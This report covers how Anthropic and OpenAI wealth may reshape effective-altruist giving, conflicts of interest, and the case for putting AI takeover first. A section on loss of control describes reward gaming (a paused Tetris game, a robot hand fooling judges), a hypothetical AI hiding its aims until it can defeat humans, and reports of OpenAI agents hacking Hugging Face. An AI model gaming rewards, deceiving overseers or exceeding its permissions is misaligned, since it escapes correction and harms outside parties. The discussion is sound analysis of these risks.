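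In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic described the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and did not specify when the money would be given or to whom. As Sataua explained, the founders can give away nearly all their ordinary shares without losing their say in the company. They jointly control a special block of votes, which makes up 50.1% of the total on most shareholder matters. Each founder keeps a part in that control by holding on to 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

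Anthropic itself plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The first 5% is worth $75 billion at the share sale's $1.5 trillion valuation. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a charity, so that it can pay groups of people directly as well as nonprofits. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

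It is harder to estimate how much Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees will give. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January that staff had individually pledged shares worth billions. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company matched early hires' gifts three to one and that roughly half of all employees take part in some form of matching. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) describes a former employee who recalled being asked in his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and who was left unsure whether the job depended on his answer. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money can appear in the 2026 totals.

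The largest single pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and can appoint OpenAI's board. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff, the head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, valued the stake at about $220 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $850 billion. Five months later Olson, probably using an older valuation of the company, put the stake at $130 billion, which implies a total of $500 billion.

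### From shares to yearly giving

Ransohoff estimated that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* gives her full range as $37 billion to $100 billion. Berger thinks the estimate is about right and has used a figure of about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. Stan (2026) stressed in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the $40 billion figure was a projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

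The estimate depends on donors spending about 10% of their charitable capital every year. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objected that rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, and that this rate hardly changed during two earlier waves of new fortunes, despite very public campaigns to raise it. The speaker thought the estimate could instead be far too low. The table applies both rates to the pools whose size is known.

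| Source of money | Value ($ billion) | Yearly giving at 10% ($ billion) | Yearly giving at 1.5% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 22.0 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic's co-founders (80% pledge) | 112 | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (first 5%) | 75 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's employees | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Total of known pools | 407 | 40.7 | 6.1 |

The total at 10% is close to Ransohoff's lower figure, but this is partly luck, because she wrote in May, before Anthropic had announced its fund or set an offer price. The total at 1.5% is still larger than the $4.1 billion that effective altruist organisations may move in 2026. To match that year's $1.5 billion for AI, the new donors would have to give AI 4% of their money if the rate is 10%, or a quarter of it if the rate is 1.5%.

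So far the low rate looks more realistic, at least for the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund expects the foundation to spend $250 million on AI resilience in 2026, which is about 0.1% of the foundation's stake. It may spend more on other programmes, but it would need to give $22 billion a year to reach the rate Ransohoff assumed.

Anthropic's staff could delay their giving in a different way. Many will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor a tax deduction at once and let them choose the charities later, or never. Such American accounts hold over $300 billion, and donors pay out only around a quarter of it each year, as Fortune (2026) complained. A quarter is still well above 10%, so if Anthropic's employees behave like the average account holder, the accounts themselves won't hold the money back. But the employees may not get around to giving. David Callahan, who edits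 the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy, though he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

### What the new donors want to fund

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which causes its co-founders will choose, and they may not have decided. Amodei presented the pledge in his January essay as an answer to the concentration of wealth, and argued that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects. His interest in comparing charities dates back to 2010, when he wrote a guest post for GiveWell about his own donations. He and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But both Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective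 altruism, and Dario Amodei denies any current affiliation with it. The only gift that anyone has announced lately is to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one co-founder would soon give to it.

By March 2026 the employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters of AI safety regulation favour. Nearly 30 employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. But they are a small and unrepresentative part of the workforce, and how the rest would divide their money between health, animals and AI is unknown.

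Ransohoff expects the new money to concentrate on the "AI transition" and what comes after it, according to a column in DT Next. Charities in other fields are preparing anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment for a supply chain of $15 mobile phones, because recipients need a phone to receive the cash. Cameron Meyer Shorb, the director of Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animals. The philosopher Peter Singer called the boom a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty.

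Anthropic's fund may do little for AI safety. The only use Anthropic discusses at any length is helping workers displaced by AI, to which it had already committed $200 million. It has not said whether the fund would pay workers directly. Anthropic says it does safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit, and that the fund is for things the company cannot easily do itself.

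Where the new money goes will depend largely on whom the donors ask for advice. An employee who gives through GiveWell will pay for bednets and vaccines, however worried they are about AI. An employee who joins one of Coefficient Giving's funds picks the cause, but the staff who make its grants now will still choose them. Giving to AI safety this way would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but it wouldn't bring in other people's judgement, which Coefficient Giving had asked for when it appealed for more funders.

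### The funders' stake in AI companies

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and sat in on its board meetings as a non-voting observer. The New York Times reported on 19 November 2026 that the couple's stake would be worth billions of dollars (reproduced in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). They had moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, and the couple have not disclosed the stake's exact size.

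Critics see a conflict of interest. Whoever controls that nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise, and the shares would probably fall if governments imposed a long pause on AI development. Even a funder who only wants to do good therefore has a reason to prefer safety work that AI companies can accept, and to persuade themselves that it is also the most useful work. The new pledges widen the problem, since almost all of them consist of shares in AI companies. According to Stan, independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

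Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid even under Anthropic's own safety policy. The February 2026 version recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Williams (2026) concludes in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and that other people should take the lead.

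Moskovitz answers that he and Tuna "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing". In the same statement, he said that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Someone protecting the share price would be unlikely to say that in the week of the share sale. The couple were also funding AI safety years before Anthropic existed, so the shares cannot explain why they took up the cause, though they could still affect which projects get money.

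Some grantees restrict the money they take from AI companies and people connected to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, from their executives or from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it has been stricter in practice and has turned donations down. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer discloses in the article that it has its own interest, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Its publisher refuses donations from people who work at the leading AI companies.

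METR's rule against taking company money helps protect its own independence, but does nothing about a funder's shares. Redwood's investigation of rogue OpenAI agents is not strong evidence of independence, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor. Elmore's accusation is weak evidence on the other side, since a funder can turn down a campaign group for many reasons. Moskovitz and Tuna could settle part of the question by naming the nonprofit, publishing the size of its stake and saying whether the proceeds will pay for AI grants.

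### Money within one network

A second objection concerns who receives the money. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accepts that bednets are a good use of donations but complains that the movement now mostly pays for other things. By its reading of the published grants, nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. The AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships whose staff come from the same circles as the people awarding it. The magazine calls the result "a playground and safety net" for a small and privileged group. It also points to Manifund, which recently hired Caroline Ellison, Sam Bankman-Fried's former colleague, who had been convicted of fraud.

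The figures are fair for one funder in one year, but they exaggerate how inward-looking the whole movement is. They leave out GiveWell's other donors and predate Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell in 2026, nearly all of which will help people who have never heard of effective altruism. The objection is stronger for AI funding, because Coefficient Giving recommends higher salaries, helps create the organisations it then funds, and needs only two of its own staff to approve a typical grant.

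Any young field has to hire people who think its problem is real, and malaria researchers are paid too. But AI safety's results are harder for an outsider to count than bednets, so its funders rely on the opinions of experts, many of whom they also pay. Grants to newcomers such as Tsimerman help a little, but regular reviews by critics who receive no money from the same funders would help more.

Jacobin also argues that AI safety can no longer count as neglected when investors value Anthropic, which it calls a leading AI safety organisation, at around $1.5 trillion. That confuses spending on AI with spending on safety. Investors bought Anthropic's shares for its future profits, and Tuna argues for philanthropy because companies have a strong commercial reason to make AI more capable and no comparable reason to make it safe. The magazine is right about some work, however. Anthropic says its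 research on safety and on how its models work internally is partly good business, so it has a reason to fund that research itself. Donors add more by funding work that AI companies would rather not pay for, such as testing by outsiders who are free to publish bad results.

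## The case for putting AI takeover first

The funders' stake in AI companies is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. AI that can outdo humans at most tasks may come soon.
2. Such AI may pursue aims its makers did not intend, and gain control.
3. The loss would be extreme and permanent.
4. Money spent now lowers the chance of that loss.
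5. Few others are paying for the work.
6. Therefore the next dollar does most good here.

The claim that AI takeover should come first ranks it against other causes, so showing that AI is dangerous isn't enough to support it. A person may be convinced that dangerous AI is coming soon but still give to malaria charities because they doubt that another AI safety grant would make anyone safer.

Holden Karnofsky made nearly the same argument in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell and was about to make AI a major priority. Toby Ord developed it in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and 80,000 Hours reorganised around it in 2025. Coefficient Giving used much of the same argument to explain its growing budget in September 2026.

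### From rapid progress to loss of control

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it by 2036 at 10% or more, though he was much surer that it was at least 1%. He also thought transformative AI might be over a century away. A 10% chance was enough for him because he was willing to back long shots if success would matter enough. He also considered twenty years urgent for a philanthropist, since donors often need decades to build a field of research.

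By September 2026, the head of AI and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving thought transformative AI might be only a few years away, citing rapid gains in AI capabilities, AI agents that write software, the leading companies' unprecedented revenue growth, and daily experience of using AI. The grantmaker also thought most of the grants would still be worth making if the technology took much longer.

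Open Philanthropy had spent years investigating these beliefs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that the team he joined in 2019 summed up its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." On "soon", Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology to forecast when AI would arrive, and Carlsmith estimated how much computation the human brain performs. Tom Davidson modelled how fast AI would improve once it became powerful, and whether it could cause explosive economic growth. Carlsmith wrote the main reports on "bad", about systems that seek power or only pretend to share their makers' aims.

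The team wanted to produce something like GiveWell's write-ups on bednets, so that a sceptic who didn't trust the staff could still check the reasoning and say where it went wrong. GiveWell's write-ups are mainly about the effect of a donation, but none of the four words is about how much a grant would lower the risk.

The argument that AI might escape control begins with how developers train it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley summarize the argument. Developers choose a reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system to score higher. Writing a rule that captures what people want has proved very hard. One system paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another exploited the camera angle to convince human judges that its robot hand was doing the task.

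A system can also do well in training while learning the wrong aim. Researchers trained a model on a video game in which it won by reaching a coin at the right end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model could still find its way around, but it headed for the right end instead of the coin.

Such mistakes mattered little while people could switch the system off or change its rewards. A much more capable system might work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving its aim, whatever that was. It would then have a reason to behave well in training and hide its aim until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response. Karnofsky had made the related point that a system might discover how to tamper with its own reward signal only once it had plenty of access to the real world, so it could pass every earlier test.

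Competition makes all this more dangerous. Companies and countries that fear losing a race may cut corners, and the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. The early examples came mostly from games and laboratories. But Coefficient Giving mentions that in 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days. The hack affected people outside OpenAI, though it fell far short of taking over the world.

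The claim that the loss would be permanent comes mainly from Ord. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so a disaster from which people recover doesn't count, even if recovery takes thousands of years. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. A takeover could qualify without killing everyone, because the systems in power could block every attempt to take it back. Permanence affects priorities because donors who neglect malaria this year fail this year's victims but can still help next year's, whereas donors who neglect AI risk could not make up for it after a takeover.

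### Whether money helps and who else pays

Karnofsky had long thought AI risk important and neglected. His biggest doubt was whether anyone could do useful work on it so early, because he assumed AI would change so much before it became dangerous that research done in 2016 would be irrelevant. He changed his mind for two reasons. If transformative AI arrived within twenty years, some 2016 methods might still be in use. Researchers had also shown him problems they could start on at once, such as how to build systems that learn what people value or detect when conditions differ from those in training. Even if the research itself led nowhere, it would train people who could help later.

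He admitted that few projects were ready to take large sums, so in 2016 he mainly committed senior staff time. His team asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few well-known researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who talked had apparently spent little time on the subject, so the interviews are better evidence that researchers were not hostile than that they agreed.

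Karnofsky also listed ways he could be wrong. His staff and their advisers might be in an echo chamber. Publicity might provoke premature regulation. Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent, or AI companies might do all the useful work themselves. His case also covered the danger of people misusing AI, not only of a takeover, and he expected AI to do more good than harm.

Later supporters have added that now is a good time to work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours argues that people can still influence AI because governments and companies have not yet settled the laws and norms for it. Coefficient Giving has asked one team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates.

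The claim that few others fund work on AI risk has weakened most since 2016. In 2016, Karnofsky knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale, Elon Musk, who was by then putting his effort into OpenAI. Scott Alexander had estimated the world's spending on AI risk at less than $5 million a year. Effective altruists alone gave about $492 million in 2025, roughly a hundred times as much. By the rough formula effective altruists use to compare causes, the next dollar would do about a hundredth as much good as in 2015, unless the danger has grown or the projects have improved.

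Supporters believe that both have happened. AI is far more capable than it was, and researchers can now run experiments on systems that did not exist in 2015. But Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is a shortage of staff time. If that is true of the whole field, a skilled person who joins it may add more than a donor.

### Counting only people alive today

Supporters combine the size of the danger, the effect of the money and its cost in an expected value formula:

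expected lives saved per dollar = people affected × fall in risk ÷ cost

Suppose that $1 billion of grants lowers the chance of a takeover that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, the grants save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If malaria charities save a life for $5,000, slightly less than GiveWell's figure for bednets, the same money would save 200,000 people. The AI grants therefore do better if they cut the risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000.

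| Fall in risk from $1 billion (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,000,000 | $125 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0025 | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The table gives no weight to people not yet born, and the AI grants still come out ahead if they cut the risk by even a very small amount. This is why many people who would put AI first say their case doesn't depend on longtermism.

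Nobody can measure a one-in-40,000 change in risk, so it is easier to ask what fraction of the risk the money would remove. If the chance of a fatal takeover is 10%, $1 billion has to remove one four-thousandth of that risk to match bednets. The fraction rises to one four-hundredth if the chance is 1%, and to one-fortieth if it is 0.1%. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $1 billion to AI in 2026. Someone who puts the chance at 10% needs only a little confidence in that spending to think it matches bednets, but someone who puts it at 0.1% needs a great deal.

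Some corrections to the formula favour malaria charities. Bednets mostly save young children, who have more years left than the average person, so counting years instead of lives would raise the break-even point by perhaps half. The formula also overcounts deaths if a takeover would leave many people alive. In favour of AI work, the same grants may prevent smaller disasters, which the formula doesn't include.

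Showing that AI grants do more good than bednets is not enough to put AI first, because that comparison also leaves out animals. A donor who cares about hens or shrimp has to compare AI with campaigns for them too, and those campaigns can help enormous numbers of animals cheaply.

### A test that governments already use

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also leave future generations out, but they use the method that American agencies apply to road safety. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, for instance from the price of bicycle helmets or the extra wages for dangerous jobs. They scale this up to the value of preventing one expected death, called the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and its lowest was about $7 million.

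Shulman and Thornley project that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They project that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over that decade.

- The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe.
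- Among 330 million Americans, the package therefore saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package is therefore worth its price even without counting the benefits to anyone else. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and the main figure of $11.8 million, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

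The weak step is the estimated fall in risk. To make a fall of 0.1 percentage points plausible, they imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. But this only restates the estimate more vividly, so it doesn't help readers who had no idea how much the package would reduce the risk.

The argument also supports government spending more strongly than charitable giving. An agency that values a life at $7 million can approve a project that costs over a thousand times as much per life saved as bednets. If everyone in the world is counted, not only Americans, spending $400 billion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million people in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. Cutting the risk by 0.5 points for the same money lowers the cost to $16,000 each, or to about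 $9,000 if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Thornley himself has used the $9,000 figure to argue that a donor who cared only about present people would save about twice as many of them by preventing malaria.

Another effective altruist disagreed, and imagined a Manhattan Project for AI safety that would cost $26 billion and cut the risk by one percentage point. It would save lives for $325 each. The $325 and $9,000 estimates differ almost entirely because of different guesses about how much spending would lower the risk.

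In Thornley's comparison, the package as a whole does worse than bednets, but most of its cost is for pandemic measures. AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion, and would match bednets by lowering the risk by 0.025 percentage points, a quarter of the smallest effect that Shulman and Thornley expect from the whole package. AI work could plausibly match bednets even if the package doesn't, but Shulman and Thornley estimate the benefit only for all the measures together.

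Shulman and Thornley had a political reason for leaving out future people. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices. The two want longtermists to ask governments for a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce the risk almost as much.

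### Longtermism as a reason to join

Claire Zabel made a similar case about recruitment in a July 2022 memo, when she was in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants for growing the longtermist community. In the memo, published as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), she argued that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was still "a crux" (a belief that would change someone's conclusion if they gave it up) for working on the most important problems. She worried that talk of the far future was putting off capable people who might respond to the plainer message that they and their families could die because a small group was being reckless with technology.

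She thought the plainer message would have been much less convincing ten years earlier, when the danger seemed remote. Since then, AI had visibly improved, more credible people had explained the risks, and respected institutions had handled COVID-19 worse than many expected.

Zabel admitted that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work had come to it through effective altruism. Jelle Donders replied that a person who wants to do the most good will work on AI as long as it is the best option, but a person recruited only to fight AI risk may not notice when something else becomes more important. Another reader pointed out that if the movement had settled on a simple pitch about effective charities in the early 2010s, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. By 2025 Zabel agreed that the movement had moved too far from effective altruism's ideas.

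Organisations had begun to change their language even before then. In November 2023, Barnes (2023) noted in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had replaced "longtermism" with "GCR" (global catastrophic risk) in the name of Zabel's old team. Barnes mildly opposed the change, arguing that the new label might attract more resources but could also harm long-term projects unrelated to catastrophes and the quality of reasoning in the community.

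Zabel argues convincingly that people can work on AI risk without being longtermists. It is harder to show that they should rank it above every other cause, and effective altruists argued about whether they should when 80,000 Hours changed its focus.

### 80,000 Hours makes a bet

On 20 March 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still covering other causes. It now thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that it could help more people enter the field while there was still time to influence the outcome.

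The organisation kept its old articles online but told readers to expect no new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. It would still cover pandemics and other dangers where AI made them worse. Its job board would still list other jobs, but with stricter criteria. It explained that it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well, so every article on another subject meant one fewer on AI. It made an exception for its general career guide, which was nearly finished and had a publisher.

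80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected. It suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and it welcomed the work of Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. It still didn't think everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

In January 2026, less than a year after publishing *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours changed its reference to "AGI by 2030" to AGI within the next decade. The organisation thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above one half. A delay of a few years makes little difference to whether AI risk is worth funding, but it can matter a lot to a student deciding whether there is time to finish a doctorate first.

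On the EA Forum, one reader who worked on AI full time and mostly accepted longtermism was still disappointed by the announcement by 80,000 Hours (2025). The reader agreed that people could care about extinction without being longtermists, but thought that ranking it first probably required longtermism or something like it. To this reader, work on factory farming looked much more cost-effective in the near term, and GiveWell's charities probably did too.

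Another member answered that campaigns to pause AI might cost only a few billion dollars per year of delay, or about $1 for each person's extra year of life. That figure assumes that a takeover would otherwise be certain and the campaigns would succeed. If the chance of a takeover were one in ten and the campaigns had a one in a hundred chance of working, each expected year of life would cost $1,000. Malaria charities that spend $5,000 to save a child who would then live another sixty years spend about $83 per year of life. The benefits to people alive today could be enough to justify putting AI ahead of malaria, but only if the odds were more favourable than these.

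Other readers thought the ranking didn't matter, because parents need no moral theory to oppose something that could kill their children. That explains why people might join the cause, but not where the next dollar should go. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, wanted organisations to act on their beliefs when the evidence changed. Messinger also conceded that the move could be a mistake and that the announcement did not fully justify it.

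### Matthews changes his mind

Matthews, the best-known critic from 2015, has since become a supporter. In April 2026, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong about AI. By then he had left journalism and worked for Coefficient Giving, which he disclosed in the post. He thanked Zabel, among others, for comments on a draft. His job is a reason to examine his evidence rather than rely on his change of mind alone.

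Matthews regretted not taking the people he met at the 2015 conference seriously. Chris Olah later helped found the study of what happens inside AI models, and then co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. Matthews thought his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously. He did not say he should have accepted the exact estimates of danger these people gave, since they disagreed among themselves.

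Matthews had wrongly assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He had also been too quick to distrust anything that sounded like futurism. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not yet exist and no one had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, so the case for expecting powerful AI depended on long chains of reasoning. He still thinks such reasoning often fails, but says it worked "shockingly well" here.

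Matthews cites recent forecasts as evidence. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted how AI would develop in 2025, and he judged their predictions very accurate. Their main error was expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* many readers had found too bold, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. By April, investment was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

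These forecasts are good evidence that the movement's AI specialists understand how fast AI is improving. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because revenue and investment can rise whether or not AI systems try to seize control. Matthews also chose forecasters who had done well, so the community may look better than it would in a random sample of its predictions. He remains sceptical of some of the community's bolder claims, such as economic growth of 30% a year.

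Replies to the post mostly debated whether the movement's work had helped. One reader accepted that the AI specialists had been right about the technology but could not name any breakthrough that had made it safer. This reader argued that AI companies had their own reasons to study how their models work, because customers want reliable products. Another replied that methods for looking inside models can already detect bad aims. In the experiment they discussed, researchers had given a model a hidden objective. Teams that could inspect the model and its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. The first reader thought the test was too artificial to prove much.

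A former researcher at Giving What We Can listed the movement's other contributions, including staff for government AI safety institutes, outside organisations that test models, and training programmes. Many of the people involved took lower pay to do the work. Another reader objected that staff and institutes are only steps towards safety, and that the list did not show what would have happened without them. Any estimate of how much the next grant would lower the risk has the same problem.

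Another reply pointed out that the movement's early interest in AI may have led to the founding of Anthropic, whose founders' pledges could pay for many more bednets and animal campaigns. If so, that interest may help the causes Matthews once feared it would displace, but this does little to settle whether the next donation should go to AI.

Worryingly, the movement may have increased the danger. The blogger henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also turned language models into useful products. People from the movement also helped work out how predictably models improve with more computing power, which made huge investments less risky. At OpenAI, Amodei pressed for a much larger model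 while many colleagues were sceptical.

A grant that speeds up dangerous AI raises the risk, so in the expected value formula the eight billion people count against it. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm in this field, though he was thinking mainly of bad publicity and hasty regulation. henryaj admits that the same advances might have happened anyway. If the movement did speed up the race, giving to malaria charities now cannot undo that, and the faster race would make good safety work more urgent. But donors would have a strong reason to avoid grants that also help companies build more powerful systems.

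## The reply that AI is a small part of the movement

Many effective altruists object when outsiders describe their movement as a campaign against AI takeover. They say AI is one of several causes and receives less money than global health. Hutchinson and Alexander gave Matthews much the same reply in 2015. Members have had far more reason to repeat it since September 2026, when the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name.

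### The attacks of September 2026

That month, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, the heads of several leading AI companies called for AI development to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that in the same few days the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would hold the United States back. By 17 September the administration was running a campaign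 of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

The following week, a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its writer was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called their ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also said that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", people who may never exist over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans.

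The adviser's mention of foreigners and shrimp was a hostile reference to global health and animal welfare, so the adviser evidently knew that the movement works on more than AI. Telling such a critic about bednets won't help much, because spending on people abroad is one of the complaints.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes the campaign to fears within the administration that regulation would let China catch up and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies have been holding up. On this reading, officials attack an unfamiliar movement to discredit a worry that many voters share. In a recent Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

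The movement also had critics outside Trump's circle of allies. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". On 12 October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had taken up the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth.

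Members disagreed about how serious the attacks were. In the forum discussion *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, one member measured public interest by visits to the movement's Wikipedia page. By that measure, the attacks had drawn less attention than the fight over OpenAI's board, and much less than the collapse of FTX. Another member doubted that the people Trump was stirring up would read the Wikipedia page first.

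### What members answered

Abi Olvera, who came across effective altruism while working as a diplomat in west Africa, published one of the fullest replies, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, on 8 October. Olvera (2026) complains that the movement is "being judged by its loudest minority" and lists what the rest of it has done. Its donors have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children. They were the first big funders of the American campaign to build more housing, and they paid for the final trial of a cheap and highly effective malaria vaccine. They have also supported work to get lead out of paint and turmeric, to test sewage for new diseases, and to ban the pesticides that people in poor farming countries most often use to kill themselves.

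Most of the list is sound, but some of the credit belongs to others. Olvera mentions that pesticide bans cut suicides in Sri Lanka by about 70%. Sri Lanka had introduced most of those bans before effective altruists were funding such work, so the fall is a good reason to fund bans in other countries but weak evidence of what the movement has achieved.

Olvera's minority consists only of people who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above 50%. Olvera contrasts them with the rest of AI safety, whose members work on topics like computer chips, cyberattacks and export controls. Olvera may well be right that the pessimists are few, but someone who puts the chance at 10%, as Toby Ord did, can still think the next dollar is best spent on AI risk. Olvera also suspects that many of the pessimists privately believe the risk is smaller and express certainty to spur people into action, but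 offers no evidence beyond an impression from conversations.

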